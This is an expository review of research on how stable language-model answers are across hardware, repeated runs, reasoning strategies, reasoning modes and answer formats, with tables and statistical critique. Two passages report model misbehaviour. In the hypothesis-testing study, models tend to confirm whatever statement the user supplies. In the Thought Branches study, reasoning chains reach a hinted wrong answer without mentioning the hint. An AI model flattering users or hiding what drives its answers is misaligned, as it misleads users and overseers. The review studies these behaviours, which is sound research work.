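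They ran two small reasoning models and two ordinary ones under greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. For the ordinary models, the BF16 figure was below 2 points. The 9-point figure is probably too high, since it is about what would result if a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct, and twelve results give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. On a set of 500 easier problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. These figures combine the effects of hardware and batch size, so they don't show how much variation one user of one service would see.

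Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. They advise others to sample several runs and report the mean with error bars. Batch-invariant kernels are another remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how they were added to SGLang, a program for running models on servers, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that such programs have begun to include them. The kernels are not yet universal; *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the difference between running a prompt alone and in a batch as an open problem.

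A fully repeatable server would help an engineer trace a fault, but close judgements would remain close. At temperature 0, the server would return the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeated runs would not show how close the judgement was.

### Eleven strategies, ten runs each

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Klein and Arora (2025) measured how much a strategy's average score changes when the whole test is repeated. They ran eleven strategies ten times each on seven tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming, science questions and sonnet writing. They used the same model throughout, but call it GPT-4.1-Nano in the text and GPT-4.1 in the results table. The smaller Nano seems more likely, because they also use it to compare model sizes.

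Several of the strategies combine reasoning with some form of search or feedback:

- ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, such as looking something up.
- Reflexion has the model criticise its failed attempts and try again.
- Depth-first tree search follows one line of reasoning as far as it can before trying another, while breadth-first search develops several lines side by side.
- Graph of thoughts can also merge separate lines of reasoning.
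- RAP and MCTS* explore possible next steps and use estimates of how well each will turn out to decide where to search further.
- Fleet of Agents runs many attempts in parallel, dropping weak ones and copying promising ones.

The table gives the mean score, its confidence interval, and the coefficient of variation. The last column gives the scores after the researchers clarified the prompts and improved the program that extracts the answers.

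| Strategy | Original score | Coefficient of variation | Score after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 0.62 | 31.3 ± 0.7 |
| Chain of thought | 8.0 ± 1.6 | 0.38 | 39.8 ± 1.4 |
| Voting | 15.0 ± 1.2 | 0.14 | 41.1 ± 1.1 |
| ReAct | 31.0 ± 2.1 | 0.12 | 39.1 ± 1.9 |
| Reflexion | 25.0 ± 1.1 | 0.09 | 41.1 ± 1.0 |
| Tree search, depth-first | 25.0 ± 4.5 | 0.39 | not reported |
| Tree search, breadth-first | 35.0 ± 2.1 | 0.08 | 50.6 ± 1.8 |
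| Graph of thoughts | 10.0 ± 2.4 | 0.58 | 42.0 ± 2.2 |
| RAP | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 0.20 | 40.3 ± 2.2 |
| MCTS* | 33.0 ± 1.9 | 0.08 | 51.2 ± 1.7 |
| Fleet of Agents | 36.0 ± 1.4 | 0.05 | 54.6 ± 1.3 |

Direct answering has the narrowest confidence interval, at 0.8 points either way, but it looks the least stable strategy when measured by the coefficient of variation. Its coefficient is high because its mean is only 3, so a change of two points equals two-thirds of the mean.

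The original coefficients are a poor guide to how these strategies behave in a well-built system. The mean score for direct answering rose from 3 to 31 when the researchers changed the prompts and the extraction program, so the original scores largely reflect misunderstood instructions and answers that the program failed to read. The confidence intervals narrowed only slightly. If the standard deviations shrank in the same proportion, the coefficient for chain of thought would fall from 0.38 to about 0.07, and the one for voting from 0.14 to about 0.05. Graph of thoughts would still be the least steady of the ten strategies with new scores, at about 0.13.

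Reflexion and depth-first search both averaged 25, but the interval for depth-first search was four times as wide. This may be because depth-first search commits early to one line of reasoning, so an unlucky first step can use up much of the effort. The choice of strategy therefore seems to affect stability as well as accuracy, and more elaborate strategies are not always more stable.

A strategy's average score can stay steady across runs even when its individual answers change, as with accuracy across prompt templates. Suppose a strategy has a 35% chance of solving each of 100 questions, independently on every run. Its score would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points and a coefficient of variation of 0.14. With 400 such questions the coefficient would fall to 0.07, although each answer would be just as unpredictable. If the strategy always solved the same 35 questions out of 100, the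 coefficient would be zero. ReasonBENCH's coefficients therefore cannot show whether a strategy repeats its answers or gains and loses correct answers in similar numbers.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* shows that results on individual cases can vary much more between runs than the overall score does. In its fault-diagnosis tests, one method that let Luna query the data scored between 66% and 71% on its three runs, but on about a third of the cases it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

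Potamitis and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1-Mini varied less than the smaller GPT-4.1-Nano under every strategy they compared. Their results for models with built-in reasoning are harder to interpret. One Qwen model had a mean of 46 and a coefficient of variation of 0.77, which implies a standard deviation of 36 points. Reruns alone are unlikely to change an average that much, so the figure probably includes differences between the tasks.

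### Easy questions

Much of the variation on hard tests comes from questions at the edge of a model's ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are reliable on questions that most people find easy. In one of its 544 prompts, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

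The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues use a score called family pass^4, which gives a model credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently, both when it repeats a question and when it answers the variants. A more lenient score, family pass@4, requires only one success. They call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap and use it to distinguish what a model can sometimes do from what it does every time.

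One study tested 18 models from leading providers. The top five answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap was far wider for weaker models, reaching 80 points for the worst.

Most of the top models' drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96 to 98% of the time will get four answers in a row right 85 to 92% of the time, which is close to the observed range. The exam therefore shows that a 3% error rate is a serious problem for someone who needs every answer to be right, but it does not reveal a weakness that single-attempt accuracy missed.

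Family pass^4 also measures more than run-to-run agreement. A model that solves three variants every time and fails the fourth every time scores zero for the family, although it never changes an answer. The same model would get full credit on family pass@4, so a perfect pass@4 score doesn't mean that a model can solve every prompt. For the doctor who asks one fixed question repeatedly, the pass^4 score for individual prompts is more relevant.

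Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in a way that makes the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Each family of questions began with a seed prompt, which they kept only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that each model gets wrong 1% of the time has an 18% chance of passing this filter, compared with 88% for a question that each gets wrong 10% of the time. The researchers also looked for failures that would seem absurd to the public. The exam is a good way to find weak spots and compare models, but its scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary simple requests.

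Failures were uneven across subjects. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A text-only triage question avoids that weakness, but it lacks the clear right answer that the exam depends on.

### Repeating the same mistake

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They asked every question ten times in identical words, first with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and then with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Repeating the questions and comparing the answers with the published findings makes it possible to separate answers that vary from answers that are always wrong.

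| Result over ten answers | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The model became more consistent between the two years, but the share of hypotheses it got wrong on every run stayed the same. Those hypotheses accounted for about 70% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, or 13.9 percentage points of its 20% overall error rate. In Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D*, Cicek stresses the variation in answers and mentions several hypotheses on which they split five to five, but such cases were not the main source of error.

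Most of these errors probably came from a tendency to say "true". When the published study had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-3.5 was right only 13.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini 16.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cicek and colleagues interpret this as a strong tendency to confirm whatever statement the user supplies.

That tendency also makes the overall accuracy of 80% less impressive. Cicek and colleagues adjust it to 60% to allow for guessing, assuming that chance alone would give 50%. But GPT-5 mini did so badly on the unsupported hypotheses that it could have reached 80% only if supported ones made up at least 76% of the sample. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, at most 4 points below the model.

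Some of the answers marked wrong may be right. A study that finds no significant effect has not proved that the hypothesis is false, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that publication does not guarantee a correct result. Errors in the answer key would affect the accuracy figures but not the measure of consistency, which depends only on whether the ten answers agree.

Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat important questions and compare the answers. Doing so would have flagged the 13.2% of hypotheses on which GPT-5 mini's answers varied. On the other 86.8%, it gave the same answer all ten times, and about one in six of those unanimous answers was wrong. A majority vote would not have helped much either, since the model was right at most three times out of ten on 17.9% of the hypotheses.

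*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* provides a smaller example of the same problem with two judges, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3 repeated its scores more often but agreed less with human ratings overall. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama 3 and 0.51 for Qwen2.5. Choosing the judge with the higher run-to-run agreement would therefore have meant choosing the much worse one for mathematics. Llama 3 did better than Qwen2.5 on instruction following, so the ranking depends on the task.

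## Does the answer change when the way of reasoning changes?

A fair test of a reasoning strategy has to keep the wording of the question the same, because wording alone can change a verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed this by retesting an earlier study of self-driving cars. That study asked models whom a car with failed brakes should spare, and labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the decisions of a small Llama 2 model changed, often to the opposite. The earlier study had also spread the victims' characteristics unevenly between the two labels, so a bias towards one label could look like a moral preference. Llama 2 is several generations old, and newer models may be less sensitive to labels.

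### Reasoning mode on and off

Madur kept the model and the prompt the same and changed only the provider's reasoning setting. His 100 scenarios include 15 trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, and 25 cases about values such as fairness, loyalty and authority. Another 20 form ten pairs that differ only in wording, and 30 form ten groups of three that differ in a personal detail such as nationality or age. The last ten are current policy dilemmas, including pandemic triage and autonomous weapons.

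For each scenario, he compared the majority of three verdicts with reasoning off with the majority of three with reasoning on. He did the same for the ethical framework, which the model picked from a list of six as the one it was using.

| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
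| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, since identical runs gave mixed verdicts on up to seven scenarios. Noise is greatest when each verdict is effectively a coin toss. In that case, three runs give mixed verdicts 75% of the time, and the majorities from two sets of three runs differ 50% of the time. This is two changed majorities for every three mixed scenarios, and the ratio is lower when the model favours one verdict. A model with seven mixed scenarios would therefore show, on average, at most about five changed majorities by chance.

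DeepSeek changed eight verdicts and Qwen changed nine, both above that limit. GPT-5.5 changed six, which is only just above it, and Claude and Gemini changed one each, which noise could easily explain. Reasoning therefore probably changed some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts, but the number is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 14% for DeepSeek and 4 to 15% for Qwen.

The framework labels are weaker evidence because they varied between identical runs on as many as 22 scenarios, which by the same arithmetic could produce about 15 changed labels by chance. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label more often than the verdict. That is true of his counts, but the label has six options and already varies more between identical runs, so it would change more often between any two sets of runs. No model moved towards a particular framework by a statistically clear amount. DeepSeek's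 share of utilitarian labels, for example, rose from 43% to 48%, while its share of deontological labels (judging acts by duties and rules) barely changed.

The amount of reasoning differed 80-fold between providers. Claude changed 1% of its verdicts, but it reasoned for only 33 tokens on average, a sentence or two, so we can't infer that its verdicts would stay the same after a long chain of thought. Gemini's 1% is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning was never fully turned off. The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but the five models come from five companies and differ in too many other ways for us to attribute this to length.

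The scenarios may also make the models look more consistent than they would be on unfamiliar questions. Madur notes that many of his cases appear in textbooks and blogs, which were almost certainly in the models' training data. A model that has learned the standard answer to the trolley problem can give it with or without reasoning. It can't do this for a question that has no standard answer, such as the doctor's question about patients A and B.

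### Do models agree more after reasoning?

Reasoning made almost no difference to how much the five models agreed with each other. Over all 100 scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on.

Madur then looked at the 21 scenarios on which at least one model had dissented with reasoning off. They included several familiar philosophical disputes, such as whether one may push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. With reasoning off, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs among the five models agreed, and alpha was 0.08, which is close to chance. With reasoning on, the average rose to 6.7 pairs and alpha to 0.23.

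Both figures depend heavily on how he chose the scenarios, and the near-chance agreement on them is mostly a result of his picking ones where the models disagreed. If one model out of five dissents, only six of the ten pairs can agree, and if two dissent, only four can. The average with reasoning off therefore could not have been higher than six, and it would have been about five if each model had answered by coin toss.

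The same selection would produce a rise in agreement even if reasoning had no effect. Some of the 21 disagreements probably arose by chance in one set of runs, so a second set with reasoning still off would tend to show fewer disagreements on those scenarios. On the other 79 scenarios, where all runs had agreed, chance could only create disagreement, and in four of them one run did disagree when reasoning was on. The disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and the others lost 16, for a net gain of about 11 pairs in 1,000.

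The statistical test gives the result little support. Its p-value was 0.026, but Madur estimates that his analysis makes about 20 comparisons. If none of 20 independent comparisons reflected a real effect, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.026 or lower. He acknowledges that the result would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the confidence interval for the rise in alpha, from −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero. The overall figures are the better guide, and they show no clear change in agreement.

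Madur also recommends turning reasoning on where fairness matters, because verdicts then depended less on personal details. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten groups of scenarios that differed in such details with reasoning off, and on one with it on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one, and Claude and Gemini stayed at one. That is four fewer inconsistent groups across five models, a difference that a few unstable verdicts could produce. On the reworded pairs, Claude and DeepSeek became slightly less consistent with reasoning on, each going from ten consistent pairs out of ten to nine. Neither result is large enough to justify choosing a mode.

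### A rationale before or after the choice

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes when it tested whether models could stand in for residents in a survey about affordable housing. Each model received a description of an American voter, including party and housing situation, and answered as that person. On scales from 1 to 4, it gave its support for a proposed development and its likely vote, once for a site two miles from home and once for a site an eighth of a mile away.

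Three open models answered in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. The researchers used 90 matched sets of prompts with four answers each, which gave 360 comparisons per model between the choice alone and each of the other two formats.

| Model | Format | Less supportive than direct choice | More supportive | Total changed |
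|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Choice, then rationale | 1.1% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Rationale, then choice | 18.3% | 2.2% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | Choice, then rationale | 12.5% | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | Rationale, then choice | 15.3% | 14.4% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Choice, then rationale | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Rationale, then choice | 35.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% |

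The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and Cai and colleagues do not report a repeat of the direct format, so the totals include an unknown amount of random variation between runs. If the format made no difference, this variation would make answers more supportive about as often as less supportive. But when Gemma explained first, 127 answers became less supportive and none became more so, and for Qwen the numbers were 66 and 8. Chance cannot plausibly explain either result.

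The middle format also partly controls for wording, since it too asks for an explanation. That request hardly affected Qwen or Gemma when the choice came first, but writing the reasons before choosing did affect them.

We still can't calculate excess disagreement, because nobody knows how often two rationale-first runs would differ. If Gemma's direct answers never changed between runs, the excess could range from about 12 points to 35. It would be about 12 if reasoning had a one-in-three chance of lowering each answer, and 35 if reasoning always lowered the same third of the answers. A planner who reruns the survey would notice the first kind of effect but not the second.

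The shift is large compared with the effect the survey was designed to measure. Moving the development from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away lowered support among the 843 human respondents by 0.47 points. Asking the models to explain first lowered Gemma's average answer by 0.36 points and Qwen's by 0.16. A uniform drop would not affect a comparison between the near and far sites, but it would matter to a planner who wants to know whether residents support the project at all.

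### Why did Phi change when the rationale came second?

Phi gave a different answer on 20.6% of the comparisons even when it chose first and explained afterwards, so the explanation could not have caused the change.

Run noise is the simplest possible explanation. The changes went both ways, with 45 answers becoming less supportive and 29 more so, and an imbalance of that size is not unusual by chance. Other results in the study make it less likely that noise explains all the changes. In the main experiment, Cai and colleagues sorted the answers about support into 27 combinations of question and type of respondent, and Phi's answers did not vary at all in at least half of these. If the same was true here, two identical runs would have to differ on about 41% of the remaining answers to produce 20.6% overall. That is possible, especially since the 27 combinations leave out the questions about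 voting, but it would mean that Phi was completely steady on half the questions and split roughly 70 to 30 on the others.

The request for an explanation may itself also have affected the choices. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes its choice, so an instruction to explain the answer afterwards can change the probabilities of the options. Phi could be more sensitive to such instructions than Qwen and Gemma. An explanation could also affect later answers if a model answers several questions in one conversation, because its explanation of the first answer becomes part of the input for the second.

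Repeating the direct format would show how much of the 20.6% is noise, and asking each question in a separate conversation would remove any influence from earlier explanations. Without these checks, Phi's results are weak evidence that reasoning first changes choices. Its 29.7% is only 9 percentage points above its figure for the choice-first format, and its changes split almost evenly, with 55 down and 52 up. Cai and colleagues conclude that giving a rationale before the choice altered choices in all three models, but their data establish this only for Qwen and Gemma.

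Phi's behaviour also matters for Madur's results. Madur's prompt asked for reasons after the verdict in both modes. His flip rates would therefore not include any effect of that request on the verdict, so they do not show how a bare verdict compares with a reasoned one.

### Why the two studies differ so much

Madur found changes of 1 to 9%, while Cai and colleagues found changes of 21 to 35%. Several differences between the experiments would each tend to widen this gap, but no one has tested them separately.

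Madur compared majority votes of three answers, which remove some of the noise, while Cai and colleagues compared single answers. If a model gives one of two verdicts 80% of the time in both conditions, two single answers differ 32% of the time, but two majorities of three differ only 19%.

The number of answer options also affects how many changes a survey shows. On a four-point scale, a model that leans slightly less towards a project may move from 4 to 3 or from 3 to 2. A question with only "for" and "against" as answers would show only the move from 3 to 2, which crosses from one side to the other. Almost all of Gemma's changes were by a single point, so a yes-or-no version of the survey might have shown fewer of them.

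The models differ as well. Madur changed a setting on large models that their makers had trained to reason. Cai and colleagues asked much smaller models to answer as somebody else and to write a brief explanation. A trained reasoning mode is a different strategy from a brief explanation written on request, so neither set of figures is a good estimate for the other.

The doctor's question has only two options, like a scenario in Madur's set, but it also asks for a balance between competing considerations, like the housing survey. She could not safely assume a rate of 1% or of 35%. She would learn much more by asking her own question several times under each strategy, which would take little effort.

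### The same mistake in both modes

Reasoning may also fail to correct an error. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how models weigh conflicting evidence in venture capital, marketing and public health. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures for the same quantity, such as the share of a company's customers who stay, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied whether one source stated only a number, described a sensible method, or added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

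In one version, an analyst reports that 75% of 2,400 customer accounts renew, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03%. For a sample of that size, the interval should be roughly 73.3 to 76.7%. When the researchers showed the models this claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the problem at least 95% of the time.

To measure how much one source influenced the estimate, Pradhan and Goley used the formula

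influence = (ŷ − c)/(a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is that source's figure and c is the average of the other sources. If the others average 80%, the analyst claims 50% and the model answers 56%, the influence is (56 − 80)/(50 − 80), or 0.8. A score of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure.

Four of the models, three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, can run with reasoning on or off. In trials where one source disagreed with all the others, its influence with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of its influence with valid ones, for all four models in both modes. Reasoning gave the models a chance to check the numbers, but on average it did not make them rely less on the impossible ones.

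Reasoning did change other parts of the judgement. A sensible method and valid statistics raised Qwen's influence score over a bare claim by 0.11 with reasoning off and by 0.24 with reasoning on. Most of the difference arose because bare claims lost influence when Qwen reasoned, while well-documented claims kept theirs. Giving less weight to an unsupported number seems like an improvement. For the Claude models, the corresponding effect changed by 0.05 or less. Qwen's sampling settings differed slightly between the modes, so reasoning may not explain all of the change in Qwen's scores.

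The average of the three settings may hide a partial success. With reasoning on, impossible statistics reduced the analyst's weight in the venture capital case, where the flaw is easiest to see. On a separate measure, each source's share of the total influence, the analyst's share fell from 66% to 44% for Claude Sonnet and from 72% to 60% for Claude Opus. In marketing and public health, the analyst's share was slightly higher with impossible statistics than with valid ones, so the effects partly cancel in the average. The marketing case is also a poor test of whether models use what they know, because no model identified the flaw more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing the claim alone.

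The pooled result therefore does not rule out that reasoning helps with the most obvious errors, but the written reasoning suggests that any help is limited. In the venture capital trials, the models questioned the impossible interval in fewer than a third of their chains of thought, and often relied on the analyst anyway. Checking an estimate by running it in both modes would usually have produced the same error twice.

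### Is a model without reasoning mode really not reasoning?

All these comparisons assume that models do not reason in the direct condition. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested that assumption on six models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini. They turned reasoning off, or down to the minimum for Gemini, and examined whatever the model wrote before its final answer. A model judge decided whether the text contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question or asserting a relevant fact did not count. Five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average.

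The table gives the share of answers that show inference, first with reasoning off and then with an added instruction to give the final answer directly without any reasoning.

| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

Turning reasoning mode off removes the separate chain of thought, but the model may still reason in its ordinary answer. How often it does so depends strongly on the form of the question. Lei and colleagues tested this on one Qwen model by rewriting multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers. The model visibly reasoned in 87% of its responses to the original questions, 90% when it had to produce the number itself, and 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. The underlying problems were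 the same, so difficulty alone cannot explain the gap.

If a model still reasons in the condition meant to exclude reasoning, the two conditions become more alike, and a study that overlooks this will tend to underestimate the effect of reasoning. The risk is small for Madur's verdicts, since each had to come at the start of the reply. It is similarly small for the housing survey's direct format, in which the model gave only its choice.

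A numerical estimate is closer to the open-ended questions on which visible inference was most common, so Pradhan and Goley's null result is more suspect. However, they also ran a separate analysis of Qwen in which they started its reply so that the next token had to be the first digit of the estimate, which left it no chance to write any reasoning. They disrupted the text describing the analyst's method and statistics, then restored it one layer at a time to see where in the network it affected the answer. The pattern was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, so leftover reasoning is unlikely to have produced the null result for Qwen.

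Forcing a model to answer directly creates a different problem, because it can make the model less accurate. On the mathematics questions, the answer-only instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points across the five models whose reasoning could be fully disabled. Starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box lowered average accuracy across four models from 84% to 33%. These models needed the written steps to solve the problems, so many of the changed answers would be calculation errors and would be little evidence of whether a judgement is stable.

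On yes-or-no questions, accuracy was near 85% with and without the answer-only instruction. This is reassuring about the quality of direct answers, but individual answers can change even when overall accuracy doesn't.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing between two settings should test them as its doctors would use them, including any reasoning the model still writes before a direct answer. A researcher who wants to know how reasoning affects the answers has to inspect the text before each direct answer and report how often it contains an inference. Even then, the findings apply only to written reasoning. Lei and colleagues make no claim about the computation inside the network, which happens whether or not the model writes anything.

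## Why can two coherent lines of reasoning reach different answers?

Gemma changed about a third of its answers to the housing survey when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing. Answers can change like this even if neither argument is flawed. If a new strategy changes which reasons the model writes, its most common answer can change even though each reason still leads to the same conclusion as before.

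### A verdict as an average over rationales

Suppose a patient with an infectious disease refuses to tell his partner. His doctor asks a model whether she should (A) warn the partner or (B) keep the patient's secret. In one chain of thought, the model reasons that the partner may catch the disease, that a warning could prevent it, and that this harm matters more than the patient's embarrassment. In another, it reasons that the patient spoke in confidence and has a right to decide whether to share the information. Both arguments are coherent, but they reach different answers because they start from different premises.

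Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, describe the process formally. The software samples a chain of thought given the question, then samples an answer given the question and the chain. By the ordinary rules of probability, the overall chance of an answer is therefore

P(answer) = Σ P(rationale) × P(answer | rationale),

where the sum covers every rationale the model could write, and P(answer | rationale) is the chance of that answer once the model has written that rationale.

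Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harm-based rationale leads to A 90% of the time. A rights-based one leads to A 10% of the time, perhaps when the chain also considers the partner's right to know. If one prompt produces 70% harm-based and 30% rights-based rationales, the model chooses A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If another prompt produces 20% harm-based and 80% rights-based rationales, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The usual verdict reverses because the mix of rationales changed, although neither argument became better or worse.

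The 40-point drop is the change in the mix of rationales (50 points) multiplied by the difference in how often each rationale leads to A (0.9 − 0.1). If both led to A 90% of the time, changing the mix would have no effect. A change of strategy should therefore have the most effect on questions where the common arguments conflict.

Voting would make this harder to notice. With 41 chains per vote, the majority verdict would be A about 98% of the time under the first prompt and B more than 99.9% of the time under the second. A hospital that tested only one prompt would conclude that the model's judgement was stable.

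If every possible chain counts as a separate rationale, the formula is true by definition and explains nothing. The real claim is that chains fall into a few types, and that each type leads to A about equally often under both strategies. This could be false. A new prompt might make the rights-based chains dwell more on the partner's rights, or it might influence the answer directly, whatever the chain contains. The total change in the probability of A is the sum of two parts:

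Σ [P₂(r) − P₁(r)] × P₁(A | r) + Σ P₂(r) × [P₂(A | r) − P₁(A | r)],

where r is a type of rationale and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two strategies. The first part is the effect of writing different reasons, and the second is the effect of drawing different conclusions from the same reasons. In the example, the second part is zero.

The formula does not cover direct answers or explanations that follow the verdict.

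### How a few words commit a chain

A small change in the prompt can alter the mix of rationales only if a small change can steer a chain of thought. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by varying the first word of the chain in small open models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger ones. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led the models to reason at length and check earlier steps, while "To" tended to produce a short, direct solution. Openings like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60% on sums in unfamiliar number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, but the short style did better on questions about capital cities.

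Nguyen and colleagues blame training examples that give a successful solution without explaining why its author chose that route. They tested this with puzzles in which a model had to find the value of a target variable from a list of equations. The first step offered two branches, and nothing in the text up to that point indicated which one led to the target. After training on step-by-step solutions, the models were highly confident in their choice of branch even when it was wrong. They also explored fewer alternatives, so pass@k fell for large k. Neither problem occurred when the solutions worked backwards from the target, which removed the choice, or when they included a short reason for each choice.

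These experiments used small models and questions with known answers. Choosing whether to check one's work is also different from choosing whether to argue from harm or from rights. Still, the experiments show that a model can settle on a way of reasoning for no good reason and then follow it confidently.

A chain can also change direction later. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined single GPT-3.5 answers token by token. At each position, they listed the other tokens with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each and recorded the final answers. They then averaged the results, weighting each token by its probability, as in the formula above but with the next token in place of the rationale.

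In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The next token was "Mia", and from then on the model almost always answered Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. If the token had been "Robin", the likely outcomes would have been completely different. Each continuation fits the name the model has just written, so a reader who saw only one would not know how close the model had come to the other.

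Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt shift of this kind in 27 to 43% of answers on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, but in none of the answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle. They tested only 30 questions per task, on a model that is long out of date. Some of the shifts are trivial because they occur where the model writes the answer itself.

The choice of the next word or punctuation mark can determine what a line of reasoning leaves out. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model solving a problem about a party. After writing "There are 4 friends", the model left the birthday host out of its count when a comma came next, but included the host when "invited" came next. The researchers produced the second version by weakening the model's preference for common words, which could also have affected the later text. They call their three cases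 illustrative.

A model need not commit to a line of reasoning at the start. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used a method that branches off from a chain of thought partway through. On competition mathematics, 83% of the branching points fell within or just after a key reasoning step. Key steps may take up most of a mathematical solution, so the figure could be high by chance, but it suggests that important choices arise throughout a chain.

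Commitment can also build up gradually. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They took 40 chains that had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, cut each one off after every sentence in turn, and had the model continue from there without the hint. The more of the original chain they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The text of the chain was enough to bias the answer even without the hint.

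### Reflection mostly confirms the first answer

A model could undo an early commitment by reconsidering it. Reasoning models often continue to examine an answer after reaching it, within the same chain of thought. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changed the answer. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, used another model to find every point where a chain stated a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next.

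More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged or, in a few cases, restated a correct answer in a different form. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is, because it includes answers that were already correct and needed no change. A chain that states the right answer six times, for example, adds five confirmations to the count. The gain in accuracy is a better measure, though it is also small. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and reflection raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, reflection corrects only one mistake in ten, after subtracting any right answers it makes wrong.

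Kang, Deng and colleagues studied only mathematics, where a model can check an answer by recalculating it. A model can't check its answer to the doctor's question this way. If it has already argued from harm and concluded that she should warn the partner, it starts reconsidering from text that supports warning. Reflection therefore seems unlikely to lead it to the rights-based answer often, but the mathematics results can't establish this.

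### Arguments for and against the same answer

The averaging formula also requires the rationale to affect the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this using 200 answers to everyday questions. They had GPT-4o write one argument that each answer was plausible and another that it was not, and gave these arguments to raters. For example, "bedroom" was the answer to a question about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument in favour was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against was that people in many households share one.

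People and 17 language models rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how the average rating changed compared with the rating without any argument. The ranges cover two question sets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge.

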